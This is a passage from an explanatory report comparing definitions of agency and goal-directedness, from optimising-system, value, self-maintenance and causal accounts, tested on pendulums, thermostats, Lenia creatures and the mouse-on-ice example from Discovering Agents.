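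### A pendulum with a movable magnet

Bedau's pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath can be used to test that suggestion if the magnet can slide. Suppose the magnet pulls the bob sideways like a spring, with a force of 88 newtons for each metre between them. For small swings of the standard pendulum, gravity pulls the bob back with 9.8 newtons per metre, so the bob comes to rest nine tenths of the way to the magnet. Sliding the magnet 10 centimetres moves the resting point by 9 centimetres. The same arithmetic applies to the thermostat, where the dial contributes nine tenths of the room's resting temperature and the weather contributes one tenth.

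However, sliding the magnet is not a very small change, since it is about as large as the resulting change in the target. Whoever moves the magnet also does the work of raising the bob to its new resting place, whereas someone who turns up a thermostat doesn't supply the heat.

An engineer could remove this difference by adding a row of electromagnets and a stored number that determines which one is on. Changing one bit would then move the resting point, with the power supply providing the energy. This pendulum is as retargetable as the digital thermostat, but it has no sensor, and nothing in it responds to the bob's position except the magnet's direct pull. Adding a way to select the magnet does not seem to bring the pendulum much closer to being an agent.

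Krakovna and Kumar give a similar case from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule depending on their neighbours. A glider gun is a pattern that repeatedly sends out small moving patterns called gliders. Rotating the gun, which is a small change by one reasonable measure, makes it fire into a different quarter of the grid, so the gun counts as retargetable. But it fires the same way whatever happens to the gliders.

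A tiny change in a system's state can change where the system ends up without retargeting it in Flint's sense. In one toy, a pendulum swings above three fixed magnets, and a slight difference in how it is released can determine which magnet it stops over. This isn't retargeting, because a later push can send the pendulum to another magnet, whereas the retargeted thermostat keeps bringing the room back to its new temperature.

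Agency also doesn't seem to require being easy to retarget. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that retargetability and robustness conflict, because if a small change can give a system a new target, something in its surroundings may cause that change by accident. A person who adopted a new goal after every chance remark would be more retargetable than a person with settled goals, but not more of an agent. Retargetability does explain why people find thermostats and robots useful, since they can easily choose what these devices do. It is therefore a better test for controllable devices than for agents.

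### Dovetail's position on attractors

The research group Dovetail, which works on the theory of agents, also counts the pendulum as an optimiser. In *Defining optimization*, the group accepts that systems with attractors are optimisers, even though most people are interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. It describes agents as a more interesting class of optimiser. In *About this wiki*, Alex Altair asks readers to treat such statements as the group's opinions, because researchers in this field agree on very little.

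Dovetail lists four difficulties, including simple attractors and the bottle cap. A third is that an observer can always claim that a system was aiming for exactly the path it took. Dovetail does not think this seriously threatens a definition, but expects a good one to explain what is wrong with the claim. Flint's definition partly explains it, because a path taken from one starting state is not a target that the system reaches from a broad basin of starting states.

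The remaining difficulty concerns ergodic systems, whose paths eventually spread out over all the states available to them. In a discussion of *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022), Altair describes the extreme case, in which a world with finitely many states and a reversible rule visits every state it can reach equally often, so no long-term optimisation is possible. Even a damped pendulum would not rest for ever in such a world, because after an immense time the heat in the air would happen to set it swinging again. Dovetail concludes that optimisation can be temporary. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only where a system tends to go within a fixed period. Either seems reasonable, since a thermostat can work even though the house will eventually crumble.

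### How small is a small target?

A more serious problem for Flint is that the size of a target set depends on how one counts states. He considers whether the universe, which is moving towards maximum disorder, is an optimising system. He decides that it is at most an extremely weak one, because nearly all possible arrangements of its matter are disordered, so the target set is almost as large as the basin.

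The same reasoning would exclude a damped pendulum in a sealed room. If one counts every arrangement of the molecules, the states with the bob at rest and the air slightly warmer vastly outnumber the states with the bob swinging. The target looks small only if the state is described by angle and angular velocity alone. Flint could reply that these are the variables anyone studying a pendulum cares about, but he also insists on analysing whole physical systems, and for a computer he takes the states to be the arrangements of its atoms. The reasoning would also exclude a tree in a sealed chamber, because its growth increases the chamber's total disorder.

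Even with the variables fixed, the measured amount of optimisation can vary. Dovetail's *Optimization* measures it in bits, given a ranking of states and a probability for each. Each bit halves the proportion of states that rank at least as high as the current one. If lower energy ranks higher and equal areas on the pendulum's chart are equally probable, the pendulum gains about 8.8 bits as its swing shrinks from 20 degrees to 0.95 degrees over about 6 seconds. If equal ranges of swing width are equally probable instead, it gains only 4.4 bits. The score is even easier to inflate for a program that sets a stored number to zero, since storing the number in 64 bits instead of 32 doubles the score without making the task any harder.

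Krakovna and Kumar do not settle on a measure of size in their definitions. They consider counting the states in a set, counting the live cells in each pattern, and measuring how complex a description the set needs. Daniel C favours a measure based on complexity, in which the entropy of a state is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description of it. This measure does not depend on anyone's beliefs about which states are probable, and he argues that the choice of computer makes little difference in realistic cases. But someone still has to decide which features of the system to describe, such as molecules or angles.

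This objection is a bigger problem for comparing systems than for judging a single one. Two people who agree to describe a pendulum by its angle and angular velocity will also agree that friction makes it converge. But they cannot say whether it optimises more than a thermostat until they have a common way to count angles and temperatures.

### Optimisers that produce their answer in one step

Some optimisers never move gradually towards a target. A program can find the lowest point of (x − 3)² by setting the slope, 2x − 6, to zero and solving to get x = 3. Mathematicians would call this optimisation, but the program has no initial guess to improve.

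Flint's definition concerns physical systems, so a defender could point out that the computer moves from one state to another. Its memory could contain almost anything at the start and contains 3 at the end. But if someone overwrites the answer after the calculation, nothing corrects it. The algebra program is therefore worse than a pendulum at recovering from disturbances, which is the feature Flint emphasises.

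A better reply is to consider a larger system. If an engineer uses the program to steer a vehicle and runs it again whenever the vehicle drifts, the vehicle and program together return to their course. This fits Flint's view that one can't always single out the part of a system that does the optimising. The reply is less helpful for an action that happens only once, such as the snake's strike, which Rosenblueth and colleagues classed separately. The snake may still be an optimising system, because it can hunt again, but the definition does not explain why this strike was aimed at the frog.

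### Where agency would begin

A scale of agency should at least put clear cases in the right order, and a scale of optimisation does not. A black hole drawing in the matter around it has an enormous basin of attraction, and hardly any disturbance would stop it, yet it is no closer to being an agent than a pendulum is. The scale also sets no threshold for agency, but that alone is not a serious objection, since people talk usefully about tall buildings without agreeing on a minimum height.

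Flint's own claim is more modest. He treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems that excludes the tree, so a pendulum can be a weak optimiser without being a weak agent. Dovetail similarly says that agents are "trying" to bring about changes, while a ball rolling into a valley is not. Its page *Defining agents* describes agents as having values and a model of the world, and proposes looking for optimisation as a first step towards finding them. Filan also looks inside the system, and regards agency as a mechanical fact about how it works. For both Dovetail and Filan, a pendulum and an agent differ at least partly in structure, which a scale based only on where systems end up cannot measure.

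The reviewer of Flint's essay proposed that agency is optimisation plus learning. On this view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing which one it is in. Taken literally, this also describes a pendulum, which comes to rest under the gravity of the Earth, the Moon or Mars. The condition excludes the pendulum only if different worlds require different actions and the system has to learn which one is needed. A thermostat with a fixed rule would probably be excluded too, because it responds to the temperature but never changes how it responds. The reviewer acknowledged that learning is hard to define without drawing an artificial line between the learner and its world, which Flint had designed his definition to avoid.

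## Self-maintenance and value as what the pendulum lacks

On several accounts of agency, a pendulum has no goal because nothing is at stake for it. It is no worse off if it jams halfway through its swing, whereas a woodpecker that finds no grubs goes hungry. Bedau makes this point in terms of value. Later writers have tried to make it without the word "good", by looking at what a system does to stay in existence.

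### The marble and bowl as an organ and an instrument

Bedau rejects S1 to S6, the six conditions meant to exclude pendulums, and then proposes that an equilibrium system has no goal if its return to the steady state is of no value to anything. Water flowing downhill and a pendulum coming to rest need not benefit anyone. A woodpecker's search for grubs, however, benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the steam engine.

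To test this, Bedau adds value to a system without changing its mechanics. In one example, an animal has an organ like a marble in a bowl, and the animal keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In another, people set a marble and bowl on a surface to measure how steady it is. The marble rolls exactly as before, but it now has a function because its rolling contributes to the animal's goal of keeping its balance or the people's goal of measuring. He is careful to describe the organ and the instrument as parts of goal-directed systems.

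The animal and the people are complicated systems, but complexity alone is not enough to make the difference. As Bedau points out, a marble and bowl could also be part of a complicated solar system in which nothing has a goal. However, the animal also has senses, muscles and feedback, which the solar system lacks, so the comparison does not show that value made the difference.

A better test would keep the feedback and remove the benefit. A thermostat still running in an abandoned house benefits nobody, yet many people would say it is trying to keep the house warm. Bedau allows for this in a footnote, saying that an appropriate person need only have believed or intended the system to be of value. The abandoned thermostat qualifies because of the intentions of whoever installed it. An identical device that came together by chance would not qualify, which is less obviously the right result.

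The value account solves the problem of the faulty thermostat that holds a house at 12 degrees. The thermostat's goal is still 20 degrees, because that temperature would benefit the household. But Bedau offers value only as a necessary condition. A river benefits the trees on its banks, and a clock's pendulum benefits anyone who needs to know the time, so something besides benefit has to distinguish these from a kidney.

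### Whether the account is subjective or circular

Bedau says that something is good for an entity, such as a plant, if it promotes or is part of interests that the entity has regardless of what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant in this sense. The vortex in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but the water isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests. Bedau acknowledges that explaining this difference would require a theory of value, which he does not attempt. That is a large gap, because someone who doubts that a woodpecker and a pendulum differ in kind will have the same doubt about a plant and a vortex.

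Some philosophers think observers project value onto a world that contains none. J. Baird Callicott, whom Bedau quotes, held that there would be no good or evil if all consciousness vanished. If goals depend on value, they might seem to be projections too. Bedau replies that his account only links the two, so one can treat goals as real or projected according to one's view of value. He adds that the value in question is not moral. Water is neither right nor just for a plant, but a botanist can find out whether it makes the plant healthier. Bedau also points out that philosophers no longer agree on a sharp division between facts and values.

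The point about plant health is the most persuasive of these. The reply that Bedau's account is neutral creates a problem for him. He had rejected the idea that goals depend on people's interest, arguing that undiscovered organisms have goals too, but combined with Callicott's view, his own account would again make goals depend on the existence of conscious observers.

The charge of circularity comes from a tradition going back to Aristotle that explains what is good for a thing by its natural function or end. If a thing's goals depend on what is good for it, and what is good for it depends on its goals, neither explains the other. Bedau notes that the problem arises only for someone who holds both theories, and perhaps not even then, depending on the details. He also thinks a real circle could be informative, since people can grasp the idea of a purpose without noticing that it involves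 value. Even if he is right, circular definitions can't settle a disputed case, because someone unsure whether a vortex has a goal would be equally unsure whether anything is good for it.

### Norms that a system sets for itself

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) try to avoid this circularity by turning to biology. They start from the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm, and derive three conditions for agency from it.

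A system has *individuality* if it creates the distinction between itself and its surroundings. A cell does this by continually rebuilding itself and its membrane. A clock's parts are joined together, but what belongs to the clock depends on someone who wants to tell the time. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

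*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider saying that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird uses the wind's energy. (The soaring hawk caused the same trouble for Rosenblueth and colleagues.) Nor can one simply measure which side has more influence on the other. The physics of a dive from a cliff is almost the same as that of an accidental fall. They settle on the idea that an agent can change the conditions of the interaction. If S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment and Q the conditions under which they interact, then

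rate of change of S = F(S, E), given Q

rate of change of E = G(S, E), given Q

change in p = H(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q.

The first two lines treat the system and the environment alike, and the third applies only at certain times. The diver's legs change p when they push off, replacing solid ground with free fall. A pendulum has no equivalent of the third line, because no movement of the bob alters gravity, the length of the rod or the strength of the friction.

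*Normativity* means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A cell meets this condition because it can fail to recover from a disturbance, unlike a planet, which cannot violate the law of gravity. The table lists Barandiaran and colleagues' verdicts on five cases, along with this report's extension of them to the pendulum and the thermostat.

| System | Individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
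|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damped pendulum | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Partly, by switching the heater | No | No |

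Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition describes a network of processes that would meet all three conditions. Each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. The network also changes how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. Living things that have to regulate such interactions qualify, and they think patterns of brain activity and social habits might too. The pendulum does not qualify, because its rod and bob will last just as well whether or not it returns to rest.

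A candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, and the wax vaporises and burns, which supplies the heat. Each process depends on another and would stop without it, so the flame seems to be the required kind of network. It also heats the air, which rises and draws in the oxygen that keeps the flame alight. The flame comes close to qualifying as an agent if this updraught counts as one of the conditions, but if the updraught is just part of how the flame and the air affect each other, the flame changes no conditions and is not an agent. The second description seems more natural, but the definition gives no rule for distinguishing a system's state from the conditions on it.

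It is also unclear whether the account given by Barandiaran and colleagues avoids relying on value. A flame and a cell will both cease to exist if certain things do not happen. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that for the cell these things ought to happen, by the cell's own standard. Someone who asked Bedau why a plant has interests could equally ask why a cell's ending is a failure when a flame's is not.

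### Attractors far from equilibrium

Heylighen relies on thermodynamics instead. A system is in thermodynamic equilibrium when no energy or matter flows through it and it has no tendency to change. He defines a goal as an attractor that a system reaches while staying far from equilibrium. A human body needs food to stay near 37°C in a 20°C room, and it cools when it can no longer use any. A pendulum hanging at rest needs no energy or matter to stay there.

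*Attractors*, in the online cybernetics encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, uses a pendulum coming to rest as its example of an equilibrium reached from many starting states. The encyclopedia's account of goals adds that a goal-directed system must actively hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. This requirement usefully excludes an ordinary pendulum but includes one that a motor holds upright, which would fall without the motor.

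But many systems far from equilibrium have attractors and no apparent goal. A thin layer of liquid heated strongly enough from below forms a regular pattern of circulating currents called Bénard cells, which returns after stirring. A candle flame likewise recovers from a draught. Energy flows through both, so Heylighen's restriction does not exclude them.

It also fails to exclude some pendulums. The pendulum with a row of electromagnets, described earlier, holds its bob to one side of where it would otherwise rest, and the coil turns electrical energy into heat while it is on. The apparatus is far from equilibrium and uses power to hold its target state, but it has no more of a goal than a pendulum above an ordinary magnet. Excluding it would require "actively" to mean more than using energy.

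Cool and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the restriction excludes too much. They study Lenia, a simulated world in which each cell of a grid holds a value between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it based on a weighted average of the surrounding cells. Some patterns, which researchers call creatures, hold their shape as they travel across the grid. Each creature is an attractor, since it regains its shape after many disturbances. But nothing in Lenia's rules corresponds to energy, so the idea of being far from thermodynamic equilibrium does not apply.

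Cool and colleagues put four creatures into ten environments with blanked-out regions, from which the surrounding cells could get no information. They started each creature from the centre in 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from these regions, although nobody had designed the rules to do this. The fourth usually died. The researchers then placed a blank patch, three cells by three, at each point of each creature's body in turn. Large turns happened only after slow recoveries in which the creature became badly distorted. The places where a patch caused these turns lay next to places where a patch was fatal.

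They explain that the creatures recover their shape but not their heading. The rules treat all directions alike, so a creature that faces another way is still the same creature, and a disturbance can turn it without doing lasting harm. They conclude that the creatures meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness, and suggest that a measure based on the geometry of attractors could place the creatures on the same scale as people and a ball in a bowl.

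The computer running Lenia uses plenty of energy, but Heylighen can't defend his restriction on that basis, because a computer simulating a damped pendulum uses energy too. So the objection to his restriction is sound, at least for anyone who accepts that a simulated pattern can have a goal. The proposed replacement is less convincing as a way to distinguish agents from other things. A ball in a level gutter always settles at the bottom of the curve, but it can rest anywhere along the gutter's length. If someone flicks it diagonally from one end, it rolls up the side, comes back down and stops further along. It has returned to its original height and moved away from the disturbance, much as the creatures do.

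Lenia creatures fit Barandiaran and colleagues' definition better than Heylighen's. Each part of the pattern depends on the others, a small fragment usually fades, and turning away helps the pattern survive. This kind of self-maintenance does not require energy.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Bénard cells and hurricanes persist because energy flows through them, and they need no information about where they are, whereas a foraging animal does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, make this difference measurable by defining semantic information as the information a system needs about its environment to keep existing.

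The measurement begins by choosing a system, an environment and a length of time. One also needs the probabilities of the system's and environment's starting states. These determine the mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing the system's state reduces uncertainty about the environment.

1. Let the system and environment run, and measure the entropy of the system's state at the end. Low entropy stands for continued existence, because a living body occupies a tiny fraction of the arrangements that its atoms could take.
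2. Go back to the start and scramble the information, by pairing each possible state of the system with an environment chosen at random. The system and the environment are each as they were, but neither now indicates anything about the other.
3. Run them again and see how much higher the final entropy is. The increase is the value of the information.
4. Repeat with partial scrambles, which blur some differences between environments and keep others. Find the one that destroys the most information without changing the final entropy. Whatever information survives is the semantic information.

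A simulated forager illustrates this. Food lies in one of five places in a row, and the forager starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. That knowledge amounts to 2.32 bits of information. But the forager can eat anything within one place of itself, so it does not need to distinguish the three middle places. Treating those three as one leaves 1.37 bits, which is the semantic information. Scrambling all 2.32 bits raises the final entropy by about 22 bits, because some foragers head the wrong way and starve.

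Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare a rock, a hurricane and a bird that stores food. A rock moved to another field lasts just as long. A hurricane moved to a different stretch of warm ocean is much the same an hour later. A bird moved to an unfamiliar forest cannot find its stores and is more likely to die within the year. They suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it is an agent.

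A foraging cell carries no map, so studying it requires a variant of the method that scrambles the information the cell acquires as it forages. Suppose that food lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and that the cell senses which. After scrambling, its reading is no better than chance, and half of such cells starve. If specifying the state of a dead cell takes 20 more bits than specifying that of a living one, the entropy rises by 11 bits, of which 10 come from the half that died and 1 from the uncertainty about whether a given cell is alive or dead. The real increase could be far larger. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million.

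The result for the pendulum is less tidy, because it depends on when the entropy is measured. Suppose many copies of the standard pendulum hang outdoors, half in a steady wind from the left and half in one from the right, and each wind pushes the bob with a force of 1 newton. Every bob hangs 5.8 degrees to one side, so its position carries 1 bit of information about the wind. To the nearest degree, the bobs have two equally likely positions, so the entropy is also 1 bit. Shuffling the pendulums between sites without changing their starting angles puts half of them in the opposite wind, and these begin to swing. One second later they have overshot to about 13 degrees, which makes four equally likely positions and 2 bits of entropy. The shuffle has raised the entropy by 1 bit, so the pendulum had 1 bit of semantic information. After 10 seconds the swinging bobs are within a tenth of a degree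 of their new resting places, and the entropy is back to 1 bit, as it would be without the shuffle.

Whether the pendulum has any semantic information therefore depends on when one measures it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the timescale to the scientist. They also suggest finding agents automatically by searching for the timescale that gives the highest score, but that search would select a moment when the pendulum's score is positive. They could reply that the pendulum's 1 bit is small compared with the forager's 22. They also warn that their method doesn't account for any energy that scrambling adds, and here that energy sets the bobs swinging.

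A deeper difficulty is that low entropy is a poor measure of a pendulum's survival, since a swinging pendulum exists just as much as a hanging one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider measuring the probability that the system is in one of its "viable" states. If a pendulum is viable as long as its rod is unbroken, scrambling the wind does not reduce its viability at any timescale. But someone then has to say which states are viable, and nobody can list them for a bacterium. Kolchinsky and Wolpert hope that one could eventually derive the measure from the system's attractors. Until then, the scientist decides what counts as surviving, much as someone must decide what counts as a benefit in Bedau's account.

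### Self-production and anticipation

*A Matter of Time* sets stricter conditions than the other accounts and separates properties that they tend to combine. A system is autonomous if it produces and maintains the structures that make its own processes possible. It is goal-directed if it also tends towards states that keep this organisation going. It is an agent only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in light of what may happen later, using an internal organisation it has produced itself. A pendulum fails the first condition, autonomy, and the paper lists "mere relaxation to equilibrium" as one way a system can fall short of goal-directedness.

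This excludes flames, vortices and Bénard cells more clearly than Heylighen's restriction does. Their order arises spontaneously, but they do not make or repair what sustains it, as a flame would if it grew a new wick. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe a possible intermediate between a flame and a cell. A self-organising process tends to undermine itself, as a flame does by using up its wax. They show how two such processes could be linked so that each supplies conditions the other needs and limits the other's tendency to end itself. *A Matter of Time* treats such an arrangement as a possible precursor of agency and calls for evidence that the arrangement regenerates its own parts.

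The paper proposes ways of getting such evidence. An experimenter can disable a structure that a system seems to depend on and see whether the system restores it. The paper also proposes an index, the share of the parts a system uses to turn signals into action that it produces itself. Parts that matter more to the system's survival get more weight. A thermostat scores 0, because a factory made its sensor and switch. A bacterium that builds all its own receptors would score close to 1. The index is undefined for a pendulum, which has no parts that turn signals into action.

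Self-production does more than anticipation to distinguish agents from other systems. *A Matter of Time* describes anticipation broadly, as the use of present states and traces of the past to influence what happens before a disturbance has run its course. A bacterium that swims towards food before it starves could meet that description, but so could a heating system that uses a weather forecast. The heating system is ruled out because someone else chose what it measures and what counts as success. *A Matter of Time* also lists Barandiaran and colleagues among those who equate agency with robust self-stabilisation, and objects that this would make flames and thermostats agents. The objection is too strong, because Barandiaran and colleagues already require norms that come from the system's own organisation. This excludes thermostats, though it is less clear whether it excludes flames.

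### Machines that pursue goals without maintaining themselves

Accounts based on self-maintenance have trouble with homing missiles, because a homing missile is destroyed when it succeeds. Principia Cybernetica Web uses a heat-seeking missile as a simple example of a goal-directed system, and Bedau accepts guided missiles because somebody intended them to be of use. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, though, a missile's information about its target can have negative value, because a missile with scrambled information might miss and still be flying. They treat negative value as a sign that a system is using its information badly, as when a mutant bacterium swims away from food, but a missile that hits its target is doing what it was built to do.

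CLEA calls survival the primary goal of every goal-directed system, yet its examples include thermostats, which do nothing for their own survival by keeping a room warm. One way to remove the tension is to count someone else's survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the artificial pancreas, a device that measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. Its readings matter to the person's survival rather than its own, so they suggest measuring the information that flows from the person to the device and how much the person depends on that information. This is close to Bedau's marble-and-bowl instrument, with the user's survival in place of the user's benefit. It would also cover a thermostat in a cold enough climate, but not a chess computer, since nobody's survival depends on its moves.

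Living things also pursue goals that do nothing to keep them alive. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Barandiaran and colleagues can say that the sting helps to maintain the colony, because their definition applies at several levels. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama suggest that an individual animal maintains its organised ways of sensing and moving as well as its body. They describe particular goals as temporary attractors within that organisation, linked to it as means to ends. This allows for many more goals, but it also loosens the self-maintenance requirement, since almost any settled way of behaving helps to maintain itself.

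A machine that maintained itself would still pose a problem for these accounts. A delivery robot that finds its own charging points and replaces its own worn parts may have goals of its own on these accounts, because charging and repairs serve its continued existence. Delivering parcels, however, only drains its battery and wears out its wheels. The robot would therefore have a stronger claim to the goal of recharging than to the goal of delivering parcels, although anyone watching it carry a parcel across a city would probably name delivery first.

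## The causal view that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects

If the delivery robot is really trying to deliver parcels, it should behave differently once its usual actions stop getting them delivered. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The system need not benefit from its goal or maintain itself, so the definition doesn't exclude homing missiles or chess computers from the start.

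Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as an engineered plug would, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The pendulum is a harder case than the rock because it responds to every push. Applying the definition to a pendulum requires distinguishing a change in a system's behaviour from a change in its policy.

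### The mouse on the ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. Three object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion: the direction the mouse chooses, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on the object-level variables that directly affect it. The mechanism variable for the direction is the mouse's policy.

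Going right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left 30 per cent. Changing either mechanism can reverse the best choice.

| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | Right |

Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, changes only an object-level variable, and the mouse can't adapt to it. Changing the cheese's usual location changes a mechanism, and a mouse that learns of the change will switch direction.

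The procedure for discovering agents has four steps.

1. To find out whether A affects B, hold everything else fixed, change A and see whether B responds. If it does, draw an arrow from A to B. Doing this for every pair gives arrows from direction to square and from square to cheese. It also gives arrows to the policy from the slipperiness of the ice and from the cheese's usual position.
2. Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the mouse's square made no difference to whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so reaching a particular square is only a means. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so the arrow from the cheese's position to the policy passes this check.
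3. Check that the policy responds because of what the choice leads to. If the chosen direction had no effect on where the mouse ended up, its policy would stop responding to the cheese's position. An arrow that passes both checks is called terminal.
4. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

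Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure labels every variable correctly under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents always choose the best available policy and that the experimenter can set every mechanism at will. A third is that terminal arrows point only to the mechanisms of decisions. This assumes that only agents respond in the way the procedure tests for. Someone who doubts that the definition excludes pendulums would want proof of much of this. Without all five assumptions, the procedure can produce false positives.

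### Pendulum, thermostat and frozen controller

For the pendulum, let the action be the restoring torque and the outcome the bob's angle a moment later. The policy is the law that gives the torque at each angle and angular velocity. Suppose someone fixes a heavy, balanced wheel to the pivot, so that the same torque accelerates the bob half as much. The pendulum now takes about 12 seconds to settle to within 1 degree instead of 6, and nothing in it makes up for the delay. The torque at any given second differs from before because the bob is at a different angle, but the policy is the same.

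The pendulum therefore does not count as an agent under this definition. Its diagram resembles one of the paper's examples of a system without agents, a chain of three variables whose mechanisms do not respond to one another.

Kenton and colleagues test a thermostat by imagining that its heater starts to cool the room. With the thermostat described earlier, when it is 0 degrees outside, a room at 18 degrees would start losing 3.6 degrees an hour. As the room got colder, the thermostat would run the heater harder, and at 10 degrees the room would be losing 10 degrees an hour. An existing thermostat does not adapt to this change, so it is not an agent.

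Under the causal view, most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, are not agents on their own. Suppose an engineer trains a controller to swing a motorised pendulum upright and then freezes its policy. The policy is now stationary, meaning that the probability of each action, given what the controller has sensed, no longer changes. If someone reverses the motor's wires, the controller will respond to its sensors as before, and the motor will push the wrong way. Retraining would produce a different policy, so the training process and the controller together count as an agent.

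A frozen controller can still adapt if it has a memory. It could detect that the bob was moving the wrong way and reverse its torque without changing any of its stored settings. Its policy has then changed if "policy" means the rule it is using at the moment, but not if it means the whole fixed program, including the part that switches between rules. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, which builds on this definition, counts adaptation with or without changes to stored settings. A language model adapts by using the earlier conversation while its internal settings stay fixed, whereas a robotic gripper can update its settings when one of its fingers becomes less responsive. The paper also requires a system to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and a thermostat neither does this nor adapts.

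### Agency inherited from a maker

If the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent, and that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from such a process. In the discussion of a post also called *Discovering Agents*, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the authors replied that people would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex results from a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. The author suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without anyone redesigning them.

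This reply also explains why a faulty thermostat gets the temperature wrong rather than having the wrong goal. Its designers would have fixed the fault if they had known about it.

But a clock's pendulum inherits agency in the same way. A clockmaker who learned that a clock was going to the Moon would shorten the pendulum's rod to about a sixth of its length to keep the same time in the weaker gravity. A hammer would qualify too, since toolmakers choose its weight for what it does to nails. Inheritance distinguishes things made for a purpose from everything else, but it doesn't distinguish thermostats from clock pendulums.

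### Comparison with cybernetics and optimising systems

Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as an alternative to the cybernetic view or as a more precise version of it. Their definition is stricter because it requires an agent to act differently if its actions would have different effects. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful, but if a mechanic crossed its rudder cables, it would turn away from the target and keep turning. A human pilot would soon notice and steer the other way.

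The causal definition also has an answer to the old worry that purposes make the future cause the past. In the mouse's diagram, the arrows from the ice and the cheese to the policy point from what happens later to what the mouse does earlier. But these arrows start from lasting facts about the world, which the mouse can learn on earlier occasions, so no event acts on the past.

They object that Flint's definition of optimising systems doesn't identify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. They doubt that retargetability would help, because changing almost any variable changes the outcome. That is a fair point about the ball in the valley, since anyone can change where it comes to rest by digging a hole. But Flint meant to avoid dividing the system, so the objection matters only to someone who needs to know where the agent is.

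### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

Someone has to choose the variables the procedure starts from, and the result depends on that choice. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer made from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out whether the readings are correct. Abel and colleagues expect any definition of agency to depend on a frame of reference in this sort of way. A later summary, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024), states that the method finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

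The thermometer example is fairly harmless because the traces found in every version come from the same designer. In the discussion of the post, Kenton wrote that he had no results but expected the presence of agency to survive a coarser choice of variables, though not the number of agents. The number changes, for example, in an actor-critic program, where the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. A detailed description of the program has two agents, an actor seeking high predictions and a critic seeking accurate ones, while a coarser description has a single agent seeking reward.

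Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, prove that the coarse description of the actor-critic program is valid. They also partly support Kenton's expectation. Because a constant utility function fits any behaviour, they require a non-trivial agent to change its rule in some circumstances. If the detailed mechanisms of a supposed decision stay the same however the other mechanisms change, no coarser model can make it a non-trivial agent, as long as the model correctly predicts the effects of interventions and preserves every distinction in what directly affects the decision.

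The pendulum's torque law stayed the same when the wheel was added, so the definition seems to correctly exclude the pendulum. But under another description, a pendulum seems to count as an agent. For the pendulum with a steel bob and a sliding magnet, the decision can be where the bob comes to rest, and the outcome can be its combined gravitational and magnetic energy there. The mechanism for the outcome is then the curve that relates energy to position.

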